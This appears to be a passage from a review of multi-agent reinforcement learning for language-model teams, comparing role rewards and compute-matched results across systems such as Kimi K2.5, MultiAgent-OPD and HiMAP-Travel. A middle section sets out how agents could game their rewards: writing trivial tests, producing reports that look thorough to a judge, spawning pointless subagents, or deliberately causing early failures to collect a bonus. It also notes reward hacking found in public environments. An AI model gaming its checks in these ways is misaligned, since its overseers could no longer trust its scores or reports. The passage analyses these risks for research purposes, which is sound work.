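Kimi K2.5 can divide a task among up to a hundred subagents. Its developers train the coordinator and keep the subagents frozen. According to Zarov and colleagues' account of the technical report, the developers do this because it is unclear which agent deserves credit for the result and because training all the agents together is unstable.

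Freezing the subagents reduces both problems, because only the coordinator's decisions need credit and the subagents no longer change. The final score still varies with the quality of the subagents' work, so the coordinator's learning signal remains noisy.

However, frozen subagents cannot improve or adapt to their coordinator. One version of MultiAgent-OPD gives a rough idea of how much accuracy this loses. When the leader and answerer learned but the searchers received no direct training, accuracy was only 1.2 points above that of the untrained team, compared with ten points after full training. This is not an exact test of freezing the searchers, because all the roles share one model and the searchers' weights still changed.

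The size of this disadvantage probably depends on how capable the subagents are at the start. MultiAgent-OPD uses a four-billion-parameter model that had much to learn about searching. Kimi K2.5 is a far larger model whose subagents can already do many tasks well, so learning when to use them may be the more valuable skill.

### How agents can game a role reward

A tester that is rewarded when a correct program passes its tests can choose tests that almost any program would pass. For a sorting program, it could use a list with one number, a valid test that won't expose a bug.

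Rewarding the tester for the share of deliberately broken programs that its tests catch would discourage this. Zhao and colleagues describe this measure, but it is unclear whether they used it. Their main description of the tester's reward leaves it out, and their printed weights for the tester add up to 1.8, although they state that the weights should add up to 1. They also report that teams needed fewer turns as training progressed, and take this as evidence of better cooperation. Easier tests would also reduce the number of turns, because the conversation ends when the program passes.

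Using a judge gives searchers a different way to game their reward. In the prompted-critic version of MultiAgent-OPD, half of a searcher's reward is a judge's yes-or-no verdict on its report. The judge is given the questions and the report but not the correct answer, so a searcher could learn to write reports that merely look thorough. The judge is also a copy of the model in training, so its standards may change as the searcher learns. Accuracy on validation questions rose early in that run and then declined, which is consistent with gaming but could have other causes. In their own method, Sun and colleagues replace the judge with the teacher, which removes this problem, though searchers may copy the teacher's mistakes.

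Bonuses for coordinators can encourage pointless activity. MultiAgent-OPD's leader earns up to 0.1 for search activity whether or not the searches help, well below the 0.9 for a correct answer. Kimi K2.5's coordinator received a bonus for starting subagents, which it could have collected by starting many without a sensible plan. Its developers added a reward for completed subtasks and reduced both bonuses to zero during training. Avalon-M1's penalty for an unused hiring budget could also encourage needless hiring, since extra specialists do not help with every task.

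HiMAP-Travel's bonus for finding a problem early may also reward the wrong behavior. A day planner receives 0.15 if it runs into a violation within its first five tool calls. This should encourage it to reject an impossible assignment quickly, but it could also earn the bonus by deliberately overspending. Suppose a valid trip scores 1, a failed one scores 0, and the planner's own score is the same either way. If the planner expects the trip to succeed with probability p, carrying on adds 0.7p to its expected reward, so causing an early failure earns more when p is below about 0.21. Bui and colleagues do not report any planner doing this. Their trained system delivered a complete itinerary for every request, so the behavior cannot have been common by the end of training.

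A common team reward removes an agent's incentive to please a judge that scores only its role, but agents can still game the measure of the team's success. Zarov and colleagues found reward hacking in some of the public environments they used and had to repair those environments before training.

### Results at equal compute

A team usually generates more text than a single agent, so it may do better only because it uses more computation. Zarov and colleagues tested this by making a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire team. In another comparison, eight agents worked separately and a ninth copy of the model picked one of their answers. The table shows simple averages over the 14 benchmarks on which the researchers ran all four versions.

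| How the trained model works | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2 |
| One agent with as many output tokens as the team | 55.9 |
| Eight separate agents and a selector | 55.5 |
| CEO with up to eight specialists | 56.3 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, letting the single agent think longer recovered nine tenths of the team's gain over the ordinary single agent. The share was about four fifths on the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary agent, but choosing only those benchmarks favours the team.

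The evidence for the team's speed advantage is stronger. Zarov and colleagues calculated how long each version would take at fixed processing speeds, which removes delays from busy servers. The single agent with extended thinking took about three times as long as the team, and the separate agents took 1.8 times as long. But these tests match compute only when the finished model is used. The researchers did not train a single-agent model with the same amount of compute, so they cannot say whether learning in a team produced a better model.

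HiMAP-Travel also did better than DeepTravel in a fairly well-matched comparison, in which Bui and colleagues gave both systems the same base model, training requests, tools and total number of tool calls. On 1,000 test requests, HiMAP-Travel produced valid trips 52.7% of the time and DeepTravel 44.0%. For a seven-day trip, HiMAP-Travel used 15% more tokens and 11% more computing time, but finished in 72 seconds instead of 190. These results support the system as a whole, including its monitor, but provide little evidence about its rewards.

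The evidence for STRONGER-MAS is weaker. With two agents and four turns, a team can generate eight times as much training data as a single agent that answers once. Extra turns alone do not explain the team's advantage, because a single agent that repeatedly revised its answers usually did worse. On coding problems from LiveCodeBench, for example, revision lowered the trained eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 25.7% to 16.8%. However, Zhao and colleagues did not match the number of tokens between the team and the single agent. In path-finding, the trained team scored 96% and the trained single agent 47%, but only the team could run code.

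MultiAgent-OPD's 4.06-point lead over the prompted critic has not passed such a test either. Its team of models processed 35% more input tokens per question and made 21% more searches, and it needed a separate training stage for the teacher. Sun and colleagues also measured variation between questions but not between training runs. Their experiment is still the closest to a direct comparison of rewards, because it changes the searchers' training but keeps the hierarchy the same. A fuller version would give each form of training the same compute and add two teams, one in which every role receives only the team's score and one in which only the leader learns.
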